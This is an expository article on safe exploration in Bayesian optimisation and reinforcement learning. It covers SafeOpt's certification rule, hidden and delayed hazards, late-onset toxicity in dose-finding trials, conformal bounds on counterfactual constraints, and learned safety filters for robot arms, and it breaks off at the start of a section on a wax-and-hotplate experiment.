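# Safe exploration when the safety constraint is unknown, unmeasured or learned from people

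## Safe exploration and the safety signal it assumes

Safe exploration is learning by trial while avoiding unacceptable harm during the learning as well as afterward. The problem arises whenever a system can learn what its actions do only by trying some of them, and some could cause harm. Engineers face it when they tune a robot's controller on the robot itself, as do doctors when they try treatments whose effects on a particular patient nobody can predict.

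Electrical stimulation of the spinal cord is a medical example. Surgeons implant an array of electrodes over an injured cord, and the right current through the right electrodes can help the patient move again. The array allows a great many patterns of stimulation. No one knows which will help until someone tries them, and some are painful or set back rehabilitation. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) tested a learning algorithm on this problem, using records of 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. The algorithm had to find the patterns that produced the most activity in the lower-limb muscles while avoiding any whose response fell below a threshold.

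The hazard in that test, meaning the real condition that leads to harm, was pain and lost recovery. The safety signal, meaning whatever information about the hazard reaches the learner, was an electrical recording of muscle activity, not of pain. The researchers treated a weak muscle response as the sign of a bad pattern, so any guarantee the algorithm could give about pain depended on that assumption.

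Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. The learning system, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward. To find actions better than the best it has found so far, the agent has to explore, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A bad experiment in a computer game loses one round, but a bad experiment on a patient or a flying robot does harm, which learning a good policy afterwards does not undo.

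### How SafeOpt certifies a new option

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues tested on the stimulation data, has the best-known guarantee in the field. It addresses the bandit problem, a simplified setting in which one choice does not affect the situation in which the next is made. There is a finite set of options, an unknown function f that gives the value of each, and a threshold h. At every trial the algorithm must choose an option x with f(x) ≥ h. A requirement like this, that some quantity stay on the permitted side of a threshold, is called a constraint. In the original SafeOpt the constrained quantity is also the reward, so an option is "unsafe" if its reward is below h.

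SafeOpt predicts f at untried options with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses a few readings to give a prediction with error bars for every option. The model treats the values at different options as random quantities that vary together, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly any two are related. With the most commonly used kernels, nearby options are strongly related and distant ones hardly at all. Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and one trial returns a reading of 1.0 from an instrument whose noise has a variance of 0.25. At the option just tried, the prediction moves to 0.8 and the standard deviation drops to about 0.45. At a neighbour whose kernel value with that option is 0.5, the prediction moves to 0.4 and the standard deviation drops only to about 0.89. At a distant option whose kernel value is 0, neither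 the prediction nor the standard deviation changes.

For any number of readings y, the prediction is μ(x) = k(x)(K + s²I)⁻¹y and the variance is σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x)ᵀ. K holds the kernel values among the options already tried, k(x) holds the values between x and each of those options, I is the identity matrix and s² is the variance of the noise. The algorithm then puts an interval around each prediction, from a lower confidence bound l(x) = μ(x) − √β·σ(x) to an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + √β·σ(x). β is large enough that, with high probability, the true function lies inside the intervals for every option in every round. SafeOpt also intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the bounds can only tighten.

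The learner still needs somewhere to start, so Sui and colleagues assume a safe start, one or more options that somebody knows to be safe before learning begins. In robotics, this assumption is often easy to meet. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) points out that a simulation or an engineer's knowledge can usually supply settings that are safe but perform poorly.

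From the safe start the algorithm works outwards. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the function can change from one option to the next. If x has a lower bound of l(x), then an option x′ at distance d(x, x′) can be worse than that bound by at most L·d(x, x′). SafeOpt certifies x′ as safe when

l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose options are spaced 0.05 apart along a dial, the threshold is 0, L = 2, and the option at position 1.00 has a lower bound of 0.5. An option 0.25 away passes because 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0, but one 0.30 away fails because 0.5 − 2 × 0.30 = −0.1. Everything from 0.75 to 1.25 enters the safe set, which contains the options the learner currently treats as certified safe to try. If trials at 1.25 then raise the lower bound there to 0.3, the rule certifies options another 0.15 away, up to 1.40. If they raise it only to 0.02, the rule certifies nothing new,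 and the learner is close to an edge.

SafeOpt chooses between two groups of options inside the safe set. Expanders could enlarge the set if their next readings were as high as the upper bound allows. The option at 1.25 is an expander because, with an upper bound of 0.9, trying it might certify options up to 0.45 further along. An option at 1.00 with an upper bound of 0.52 could certify options only up to 0.26 further along, which is no further than the safe set already extends. Maximisers might still be the best option, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. If that highest lower bound is 0.5, an option with an upper bound of 0.4 is not a maximiser. Among all expanders and maximisers, SafeOpt tries the one with the widest interval, takes a reading, updates the Gaussian process and repeats.

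As long as the true function stays inside its intervals, f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, so every certified option is safe. Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the run falls below the threshold and the algorithm finds, after a finite number of trials, an option within ε of the best one it could safely reach. The user picks δ and ε. With δ = 0.05, the chance that the entire run has no violations is at least 95 per cent, which is a much stronger guarantee than a 95 per cent chance of safety on each trial.

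The condition "could safely reach" matters because SafeOpt never crosses an unsafe region to get to a safe one on the other side. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extends the method for robots because the best policy may lie on that far side. Inside the reachable region, SafeOpt behaved as the theorem predicts. In simulations with 100 random functions, it very seldom sampled a value below the threshold, while a standard bandit algorithm with no safety rule did so repeatedly. On the rat data, the standard algorithm soon chose a pattern below the threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable patterns.

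### The reading behind the guarantee

In each round of the SafeOpt loop, the learner chooses x and then receives y = f(x) + noise. Later work made the constraint more general but kept this feedback. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated safety from performance, since a robot controller can follow its path closely and still overshoot or demand more from the motors than they can give. Their version has one performance function and q safety functions, and every experiment returns q + 1 measurements. For an obstacle, the safety function might be the smallest distance between robot and obstacle during the flight, which somebody must be able to measure. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) explicitly assumes that the learner also receives noisy feedback on the safety constraint at every round. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise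 models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) relaxes earlier assumptions about the noise, but each experiment still yields a noisy value for every constraint.

Without the safety reading, the only information about the safe start is that its value is at least h, so l(x) = h. The rule for adding a neighbour x′ then becomes h − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, which holds only at distance zero. The safe set therefore never grows beyond the starting points, which is harmless but makes the method useless for exploration.

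Measuring the wrong quantity is worse. The confidence intervals still shrink, the safe set still grows and the proof still holds, but only for the measured quantity. If a stimulation pattern produced both strong muscle activity and severe pain, SafeOpt could certify it as safe and might well choose it, because it is looking for strong activity.

A person can supply the safety signal. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which uses SafeOpt's certification rule but expands the safe set first and then searches it for the best option. One reason for separating the stages was that the first could consist entirely of asking the patient how comfortable the stimulation is. The researchers tested the algorithm on one tetraplegic patient in 564 trials over ten weeks of gripping experiments, and it chose no unsafe pattern.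 After about 400 trials, its patterns outperformed the physicians' best choice. This is impressive for a live medical experiment, but it involved only one patient, who could say at each trial what hurt. The method also assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same from week to week, which the researchers list as a limitation.

Critics of SafeOpt have mostly questioned the assumptions that turn readings into intervals. The multiplier β depends on a bound on the function's norm, which measures how complicated the function is in terms of the chosen kernel. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), it currently seems impossible to derive such a bound from reasonable prior knowledge in practically relevant cases. A bound that is too small easily leads to safety violations, while one that is far too large can leave the algorithm stuck at its safe start.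 *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that safety depends on this bound, yet nobody can ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. The Lipschitz constant has a similar weakness. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) call it a difficult tuning parameter in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* and do without it. To address the problem with the norm, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes a method that deliberately over-estimates the norm from data and has its own safety proof.

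These objections are serious, and they bear on whether the guarantee holds for a real robot. But they all concern how much a learner may infer from its readings, so resolving them all would not remove its need for readings.

The term "unknown constraint" can refer to a constraint that is measured or one that is not. In the SafeOpt literature, the constraint function is unknown, but each trial gives a noisy measurement of it. In the other usage, nothing measures the hazard at all. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, make nearly the same distinction for engineers who use simulations to search for good designs. They call a constraint known if it appears explicitly in the problem statement, even if checking it takes an expensive simulation, so SafeOpt's unknown function counts as a known constraint. A hidden constraint is missing from the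 problem statement, and the solver typically detects it only when a simulation crashes. They add that "a violation may go unnoticed", and they list "unknown", "unspecified" and "forgotten" as other names for hidden constraints.

Their taxonomy also separates constraints that give a degree of violation from those that give only a yes or no. One example is a simulator that raises a flag if a toxicity level was reached at some point, without showing when or by how much. SafeOpt's certification rule needs the degree, because a margin of 0.5 certifies neighbours up to 0.25 away, whereas a bare "safe" does not show how far the learner may step. Some signals therefore fall between a graded reading at every trial and no reading at all, and carry some information but not the kind the rule uses.

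### When a cost arrives with every step

A robot that drives through a building does not make isolated choices. Where it goes now decides what it can do next, and harm may build up over many steps. For such problems the usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function r(s, a), a cost function c(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a budget d. The cost function scores how unsafe it is to take action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

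maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over the possible courses of events under π, and the sums run over all steps t. The discount makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 now counts in full, and the same cost ten steps later counts for about 0.35.

This constraint is looser than SafeOpt's because it limits the expected total, so one run may exceed the budget if others stay well below it. Some researchers replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to the worst runs.

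If the cost is kept separate from the reward, an agent cannot make up for harmful behaviour by collecting more reward, as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the paper's algorithm, SOOPER, the safe start is a whole policy, cautious and mediocre, which the designers obtain from earlier data or a simulator. At each step, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic, discounted forecast of the cost still to come if it takes its intended action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the intended action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent goes ahead if the forecast is 3 but not if it is 5. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode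 of learning. They tested the algorithm in simulation and on real hardware.

If the cost function assigns a hazard zero cost, the hazard adds nothing to the running total, however often the agent encounters it. SOOPER's forecast also adds a penalty wherever the agent is unsure how its surroundings will respond, which may keep the agent away from unfamiliar places for a while. But the penalty shrinks as the agent gathers data and its uncertainty falls, so any accidental protection against unscored hazards fades too.

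Other work from 2026 makes the same assumption. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the agent receives both a reward and a cost at each time step, and *SGPC* (2026) includes a cost function and a cost limit in its problem definition. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) also start from the standard definition, with a cost that comes "from the environment". But they argue that many real constraints are too complex or too subjective for anyone to write down, so they try to learn the cost from people's judgements instead. They had to argue for this departure, which indicates how settled the assumption is.

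Assuming a safety signal is natural in benchmarks. A simulator tracks the position of every object, so its programmers can make it return a cost of 1 whenever the robot touches a vase. Outside the simulator, someone has to anticipate that the robot might break vases and build a detector for the contact.

### Four ways the signal can be missing

A latent hazard is one that does not show in anything the learner observes. Even an attentive driver with good eyesight can miss black ice, for example, because the frozen stretch of road looks just like the wet one before it. The two situations produce identical observations but only one is dangerous, so a prediction based on those observations has to treat them alike. More trials do not help the learner distinguish them unless something else about the situation reveals the difference.

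The harm from a delayed hazard shows up late, as when someone feels comfortable on a beach all afternoon and finds the burn in the evening. Baumann and colleagues observe that SafeOpt assumes a violation happens instantaneously. It treats each reading as a fact about the option just tried, so if the effect of one trial appears three trials later, the model attributes the harm to the wrong option. By then it may also have certified the neighbours of the harmful option as safe.

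A hazard can also be easy to measure and still go unmeasured because nobody has fitted the sensor or written the check. This is an uninstrumented hazard. Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler is invisible and odourless, and many homes have no alarm, although a cheap one would detect it. An observer can miss black ice even when looking in the right place, whereas somebody could have decided in advance to measure an uninstrumented hazard. They would have had to think of the hazard first, however, and Le Digabel and Wild's word "forgotten" fits this case well.

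Some hazards are recognisable only to a person. A passenger may find a lane change frightening even though the car touched nothing, broke no rule and kept its distance. Li and colleagues give uncomfortable driving manoeuvres as an example of a requirement that is hard to quantify and depends on human preference. Speedometers and accelerometers measure the car's motion, but not the passenger's discomfort. The safety signal therefore has to come from an overseer, a person who blocks, labels or compares the agent's behaviour or answers questions about it. Overseers get tired, may notice a hazard too late, and can judge an unsafe action to be safe.

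Real cases mix these types. Only the patient can recognise pain under spinal stimulation, and a stimulation pattern that slowly damages recovery would also be a delayed hazard. The distinctions still matter in practice because a better sensor helps with carbon monoxide but not with the frightened passenger.

When no instrument measures safety, someone has to specify what counts as unsafe, through a formula, a set of labels or ongoing judgements. Some researchers conclude that safe exploration then reduces to getting this specification right. Testing that conclusion requires evidence on whether an agent with a correct specification could still do unacceptable harm while it learns to apply it.

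## Analyses and simulations of a safety signal that is missing, late or estimated

A hypothetical machine with one dial is simple enough to work out exactly how a missing, misleading or late signal affects a safety guarantee. The dial setting, x, runs from 0 to 1, and the reward equals x. A sensor measures 0.9 − x, which must stay at or above 0. The machine also does harm whenever 0.6 − x is below 0, but no sensor measures that quantity.

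### A dial with a hidden limit

Suppose the engineers know that the setting 0.2 is safe, and they give SafeOpt the correct limit of 1 on how fast the measured quantity can change. Without noise, the sensor reads 0.7 at the safe start, so the algorithm certifies every setting within 0.7 of it, up to 0.9. Reward rises with the dial, so the algorithm soon settles at 0.9. The measured constraint holds at every trial, as SafeOpt guarantees. But the true margin at 0.9 is −0.3, and every trial above 0.6 does harm.

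A cleverer algorithm would do no better, because the learner cannot tell this machine from an identical one without the hidden hazard. It can either take both to 0.9 and do harm on the hazardous one, or hold both at 0.6 and give up a third of the reward on the safe one. It needs information from outside the trials to know which machine it has.

A bound on how far the sensor's reading can exceed the true margin is information of this kind. The reading is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true margin, and in this example it is always 0.3 too high. If the engineers know that it is never more than 0.3 too high, they can require a reading of at least 0.3 instead of 0. The true margin is then at least 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and the dial stops at 0.6. If they wrongly assume a gap of 0.2, the learner reaches 0.7 and does harm. If they assume a gap of 0.5, the learner stops at 0.4, which is safe but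 wasteful.

Proxy readings alone cannot show which of these numbers is right. At the setting 0.2, the sensor reads 0.7 whether the true margin is 0.4 or 0.1. Telling them apart requires measuring the sensor reading and the true margin together at least some of the time. Even then, pairs collected at low settings provide little evidence about high ones if the gap between the two quantities might widen as the setting increases.

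In the next case, people harmed by a trial report it, but only after two more trials. The learner raises the dial from 0.5 in steps of 0.1. If it assumes a trial was safe because no one has reported harm yet, it tries 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 before the first report arrives, about the trial at 0.7. By then it has run three harmful trials. A learner that waited for the outcome of each trial before starting the next would have run only one.

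The learner can avoid even that one if the late signal gives the true margin rather than only reporting an injury. The reading from 0.5 is 0.1, so the learner can certify settings up to 0.6. The reading from 0.6 is 0, so it can certify nothing higher. If the learner treats a result that hasn't arrived as missing data and certifies nothing from it, the delay slows it down, but it still stops at 0.6 without hurting anyone.

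### Late side effects in cancer trials

Cancer researchers face the delayed version of this problem with patients. In a phase I trial, they usually give a new drug to people for the first time, at a series of rising doses. They want to find the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest dose at which the probability of a severe side effect stays close to or below a target, usually 20 to 30 per cent. The constraint is a rate of harm that doctors accept in advance, which is much looser than SafeOpt's aim of no violations.

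Trials have traditionally counted only the side effects that appear in the first cycle of treatment, generally 28 days, so a patient whose side effects start later counts as having had none. Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities*, cite a review of 445 patients in 36 trials in which 57 per cent of the severe side effects came after the first cycle. The delay can be long with drugs that act on the immune system. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* reports that among 576 melanoma patients on one such drug, nivolumab, the median time to onset ranged from 5 weeks for skin problems to 15 weeks for kidney problems.

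A longer observation period catches more of the harm, but new patients then arrive before earlier patients' results are known. If one participant joins every week and each needs 28 days of observation, three earlier outcomes may still be pending when the fifth arrives, as *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* calculates. The trial could suspend enrolment until the results are in, but Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs*, point out that this would turn away people whose disease may be getting rapidly worse and who may have no other treatment left. Waiting can therefore harm patients, whereas with the imaginary dial it only took time.

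*Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (Cheung and Chappell, 2000) proposes a way to keep enrolling patients when side effects may appear late. It builds on the continual reassessment method, which fits a curve for the probability of a severe side effect at each dose. A common form of the curve is p = α^exp(a), where α is the probability guessed for that dose before the trial and the single unknown a moves the whole curve up or down. After each result, the method updates a, and the next patients get the dose whose estimated probability is closest to the target.

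The time-to-event version weights each patient who has had no severe side effect by the fraction of the observation period completed, so a patient whom doctors have watched for 4 of 12 weeks has a weight of one third. The likelihood measures how well a candidate value of p fits the data. A patient with weight w contributes a factor of 1 − wp to it, which becomes 1 − p after all 12 weeks. A patient who has had a severe side effect contributes p, whenever it happened. If p is 0.3, the factor for a patient without a severe side effect is 0.7 after 12 weeks, 0.9 after 4 weeks and 1 on the first day, when the absence of a side effect provides no evidence about p.

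Suppose six patients have taken the same dose. One had a severe side effect, two finished the 12 weeks unharmed, and three are at week 4 without a severe side effect so far. Counting the three pending patients as safe gives a risk of one in six, or 17 per cent, and leaving them out gives one in three, or 33 per cent. Weighting each of them by the third of the 12 weeks they have completed gives a best-fitting value of about 26 per cent.

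Doctors use the method. *Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy* describes a lung cancer trial of radiotherapy with the drug olaparib that switched from a conventional design to this one to count late side effects.

Giving a patient a weight of one third after one third of the observation period is right if side effects arrive evenly. If most come in the last month of a three-month period, a patient who is well at week 4 has passed much less than a third of the risk. Liu, Yin and Yuan (2013), in *Bayesian data augmentation dose finding with continual reassessment method and delayed toxicity*, simulated 5,000 trials of 36 patients in which 70 per cent of the severe side effects came in the second half of such a period. A new group of three patients arrived about every two weeks. When the trial waited for every outcome, it took 36.4 months and gave 9.0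 patients on average a dose above the tolerated one. The time-to-event method, with weights that adapt to the timing seen so far, took 9.0 months and overdosed 15.5 patients on average.

So the method gained speed partly by reducing safety. The timing of side effects explains only some of the difference, since the number was still 13.0 when they were spread evenly over time. The rest presumably comes from raising the dose while so many results are still pending.

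Leaving out the pending patients overdosed only 4.0 patients, but it made the method overestimate the risk. A patient who has a severe side effect enters the data at once, while a patient who stays well is counted only after three months, so the observed results contain too many side effects. The method found the right dose in 48 per cent of the simulated trials, compared with 62 per cent with full waiting, and recommended no dose in about 14 per cent. Statisticians call missing data of this kind non-ignorable, because whether a result is missing depends on what the result will be.

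Liu and colleagues fill in the missing results by repeated random draws. If s is the share of side effects that would still be to come at this point in the observation period, a patient who is well so far will have one later with probability

ps / (1 − p + ps).

If side effects arrive evenly over twelve weeks, four weeks without one lower the probability of a side effect from 0.30 to 0.22. If only a tenth of side effects appear in the first four weeks, the probability falls to 0.28. The method estimates the timing and the dose curve together. In the same simulations it took 8.9 months, overdosed 10.4 patients and found the right dose 56 per cent of the time, so it kept most of the safety of waiting while taking a quarter of the time.

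The same paper applies the method to an oesophageal cancer trial. On day 57, six patients were under observation and none had had a severe side effect, yet the estimated risk at the lowest dose had risen from 17 to 32 per cent since day 28. Twice as many results were now outstanding, and the algorithm went back from the second dose to the lowest. It raised the dose again as the first patients neared the end of their observation. All three patients given the fourth dose had severe side effects, and the trial settled on the third dose.

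Zhou and Ji distinguish two kinds of mistake to separate the effect of delay from other causes of overdosing. An overdosing decision gives a patient more than the tolerated dose. Some are inevitable even with complete data, because three patients in a row can by chance avoid severe side effects on a dose that is too strong. An incompatible decision is one that the trial would not have made had it waited for everyone's results, so only delay causes it. They describe a rule that suspends enrolment whenever the probability that complete data would lead to a lower dose passes a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, the trial never takes a step that the missing results could show to be too aggressive. They also forbid any increase until at least one patient at the current dose has completed observation without a severe side effect.

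Such rules matter most when the starting assumptions are wrong. Barnett and colleagues compared eight designs for late side effects, with 5,000 simulated trials of each in every scenario. In one scenario all six doses were unsafe. With standard stopping rules in place, the two best designs halted for safety in a little over 70 per cent of trials. Another halted in only 29 per cent, recommended the lowest dose in half, and treated 14 patients on average, which the researchers call unacceptable. They attribute this to the design's prior, which amounted to several imaginary patients on the lowest dose and was probably too strong. In SafeOpt's terms, the design assumed a safe starting point that did not exist. However, one of the two best designs in this scenario also halted half the trials in another scenario, where the lowest dose was the right one.

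Barnett and colleagues also simulated a sharp jump in risk, from 5 per cent in the first cycle at the three lower doses to 80 per cent at the three higher ones. With minimal stopping rules, most designs gave the third and fourth doses to similar numbers of patients, despite the difference in risk.

### When the comparison never happened

A doctor who tries a new blood-pressure drug can measure how far the patient's pressure falls. How far it would have fallen in the same patient on the standard drug is a counterfactual, the result of something that did not happen, and no amount of waiting will reveal it. If safety means "not much worse than the standard treatment", one half of the constraint is permanently out of sight. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, tackle this case. Their constraint at trial t is

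Y(xₜ) − Y(xₜˢᵒᶜ) + ω ≥ 0,

where Y is the outcome (higher is better), xₜ is the treatment the patient received, xₜˢᵒᶜ is what the standard of care would have prescribed, and ω is the loss that the user will tolerate.

An ordinary prediction of the missing outcome is not enough, because it may well be too low, and then a harmful treatment passes. Avery and colleagues use an upper bound instead. They take records of people who received the standard treatment and train a predictor on one part of them. On the other part, the calibration set, they calculate how far each actual outcome exceeded its prediction. The bound for a new patient is

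U = Ŷ + Q,

where Ŷ is the prediction and Q is an excess large enough to cover a share 1 − ε of cases. Statisticians know this technique as split conformal prediction.

It works by ranking patients by their excess. Suppose there are 99 calibration patients and one new patient from the same population. The new patient's excess is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it is the largest is 1 in 100. Setting Q to the largest excess in the calibration set therefore gives ε = 0.01. This holds for any distribution of errors, even if the predictor is poor, though Q is then large. With fewer than 99 calibration patients, no finite bound achieves this ε.

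Suppose standard care is predicted to lower blood pressure by 10 points, Q is 6 and ω is 2. The new drug must then lower it by at least 10 + 6 − 2 = 14 points. If the standard drug would really have achieved 11, a new drug that achieves 12 is better but still counts as a violation. Using the upper bound causes false alarms of this sort. When the optimiser falls back on the standard treatment, the constraint holds automatically.

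The bound then goes into an existing version of SafeOpt that widens its error bars when too many trials have violated the constraint. This version limits the share of violations over the whole run to a rate α that the user picks. With α = 0.1, up to ten trials in a hundred may violate the constraint, which is a far weaker guarantee than the original SafeOpt's.

Two things can now go wrong. The optimiser can choose a treatment that fails the estimated constraint, and the bound U can be too low, so that a real violation passes unnoticed. To leave room for the unnoticed ones, Avery and colleagues have the optimiser aim for a stricter rate α′ that satisfies

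α′ + ε(1 − α′) ≤ α, or α′ ≤ (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, α′ is about 0.04. With four estimated quantities, each with its own ε of 0.01, α′ falls to about 0.01. The factor 1 − α′ relies on the assumption that the bound fails no more often on trials that look safe than on the others. Without that assumption, α′ and ε add, and the total in the first example could reach 0.0504 instead of 0.05, a negligible difference.

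To test the method, the researchers needed cases in which they could obtain the outcome that the algorithm could not observe. One was a simulator of a chemical reaction, which can compute what the standard temperature and acidity would have produced. The objective was a high yield, and the constraint compared a second property of the reaction with its value under the standard settings. The other was MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The objective there was to recommend less popular films without letting a user's rating fall much below the rating for a standard recommendation, drawn at random from the five most popular films. The test users had rated all of those films, so the researchers could compare the ratings.

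With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the rate of apparent violations stayed below 10 per cent in both settings over ten random seeds per experiment, and only a few of these violations were real. A version with access to the true standard outcome came closer to the permitted 10 per cent because it could be less conservative. An optimiser with no safety rule far exceeded that limit. The results were similar when the calibration data came from a different policy, provided that the researchers reweighted the records to resemble data from the standard policy.

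In the sensitivity analysis, noisy data or a bad predictor made Q larger, so the optimiser fell back on standard care more often, but violations stayed below α. Wrong weights, however, reduced coverage. When the researchers calibrated on people with one range of characteristics and tested on people with another, coverage fell further short the less the two groups overlapped. In a separate experiment, the population changed abruptly during the run. The violation rate stayed below α with correct reweighting, but the guarantee failed when the algorithm ignored the change, and the failure was worst when the change came early. A user cannot calculate the shortfall in coverage beforehand because it depends on outcomes not yet observed.

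Q is the safety margin from the dial example, but here it is backed by paired data. Avery and colleagues write that their method extends trivially to any constraint with an estimated quantity. That claim seems too strong, because the method needs records of cases like the new ones in which somebody measured the quantity, and no such records exist for the dial's hidden hazard. They are more careful about medicine, where they say that controlling the violation rate is not sufficient by itself.

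### A smoothness constant that users cannot know

Even when a sensor measures the right quantity on time, SafeOpt needs an upper bound on the function's norm, a smoothness constant that users usually cannot know. For many kernels, the norm grows when the function varies quickly, but knowing this does not give users a numerical bound. Several of the mathematical descriptions of the norm reviewed in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* yield only lower bounds, which are no use for safety. Users also cannot tune the constant by trial and error, because the first error may be the crash that the algorithm is meant to prevent.

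Programmers have mostly avoided the problem by setting the error bars to a fixed two, three or four standard deviations, but the proof doesn't hold for error bars set this way. The researchers tested whether this matters in practice by generating 100 random functions, each with a norm of exactly 10, and running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. The last row of the table is their proposed fix.

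| How the algorithm decides what is safe | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never began exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
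| Slope limit and noise limit only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

A user has only one function, and the algorithm may do badly on it even though the averages over a hundred functions in the first two rows look tolerable. The algorithm was supposed to keep the chance of any violation in a run below 1 per cent. With the correct norm it did, but it was so cautious that nearly a third of runs made no progress.

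The repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision altogether. It needs a limit L on how fast the function can change and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at option x, it certifies an option x′ at distance d if

y − E − L·d ≥ h.

If a trial at x gives a reading y with noise of at most E, the true value at x is at least y − E. That value can fall by at most L·d over a distance d, so LoSBO certifies an option x′ at that distance as safe if y − E − L·d is at least the safety threshold. With a reading of 0.5, noise of at most 0.1, L = 2 and a threshold of 0, it certifies options up to 0.2 away. If E and L are correct limits, no trial is unsafe, whereas SafeOpt guarantees this only with high probability. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified option to try, so a bad model can slow the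 search but cannot make it dangerous. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will get close to the best reachable option, but in these simulations it ended with better options on average than SafeOpt with the correct norm.

Engineers can at least reason about a limit on slope. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving it from physics or from a detailed simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge case by case whether the assumption is reasonable. It probably is in many control problems. But some responses jump, as in the cliff that Barnett and colleagues simulated, where a slope limit taken from the three mild doses would have been disastrously wrong at the fourth. Estimating the slope during the run does not solve this problem, because the trials used for the estimate already have to be safe.

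The zero in the last row of the table also depends on an advantage that no engineer has. The researchers had generated the function themselves, so they could set the slope limit by evaluating the function on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent. Their simulation shows that LoSBO is safe when its two limits are right. It cannot show that the limits for a particular robot are right, just as the simulated cancer trials cannot show when a new drug's side effects will appear. Given the dial from the start of this section, with its correct slope limit of 1 and a perfect sensor, LoSBO would also certify 0.9. Only evidence about a real machine can settle whether it has a second limit at 0.6.

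## Robot experiments in which the sensors do not show the hazard

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) set up a robot arm to hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax overheats at a certain temperature, which an ordinary colour camera does not measure, so the limit is hidden much like the dial's. The researchers gave the robot both a colour camera and an infrared one, which let them test its safety system without the infrared images.

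### How a latent safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action a robot plans to take and overrides those likely to lead to failure. Older filters need equations for how the robot moves and a formula for what counts as failure, but nobody has a good formula for a failure such as spilling a bag of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore had people label visible failures in recorded images, and built a filter on top of a world model.

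A world model is a learned simulator. One network, the encoder, compresses the latest images and a memory of earlier ones into a latent state, which in the wax experiment is a list of 544 numbers. "Latent" here means internal to the model, unlike in "latent hazard". A second network predicts the next latent state after a given action, and a third turns latent states back into images. Training adjusts all three until the predicted images match the recorded ones, but the latent state may still lack information that matters for safety. A classifier ℓ, trained on the labelled examples, gives each latent state z a score that is negative for failure.

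From these scores the filter learns a value V(z), roughly the worst score the robot will meet from z onwards if it acts as safely as it can. Training repeats the update

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)]},

where z′ is the predicted next state after action a, and γ is so close to 1 that the first term hardly counts. Suppose the current state scores 0.5, holding the pan still leads to a state with value −0.2, and lifting it leads to one with value 0.4. Then V(z) is 0.4, the smaller of 0.5 and 0.4. If lifting led to −0.3 instead, V(z) would be −0.2, which means that failure is coming whatever the robot does, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

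The override rule allows the planned action if V(z′) is above a small threshold ε and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest value. Kim and colleagues set ε to 0.3 for the wax. In the first case above, the filter would lift the pan instead of letting the arm hold still. In the second, it would also override the plan, but the action it rated safest would be to hold still. An error in the world model can therefore make the filter choose the wrong substitute action as well as misjudge when to override.

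### The wax and the hotplate

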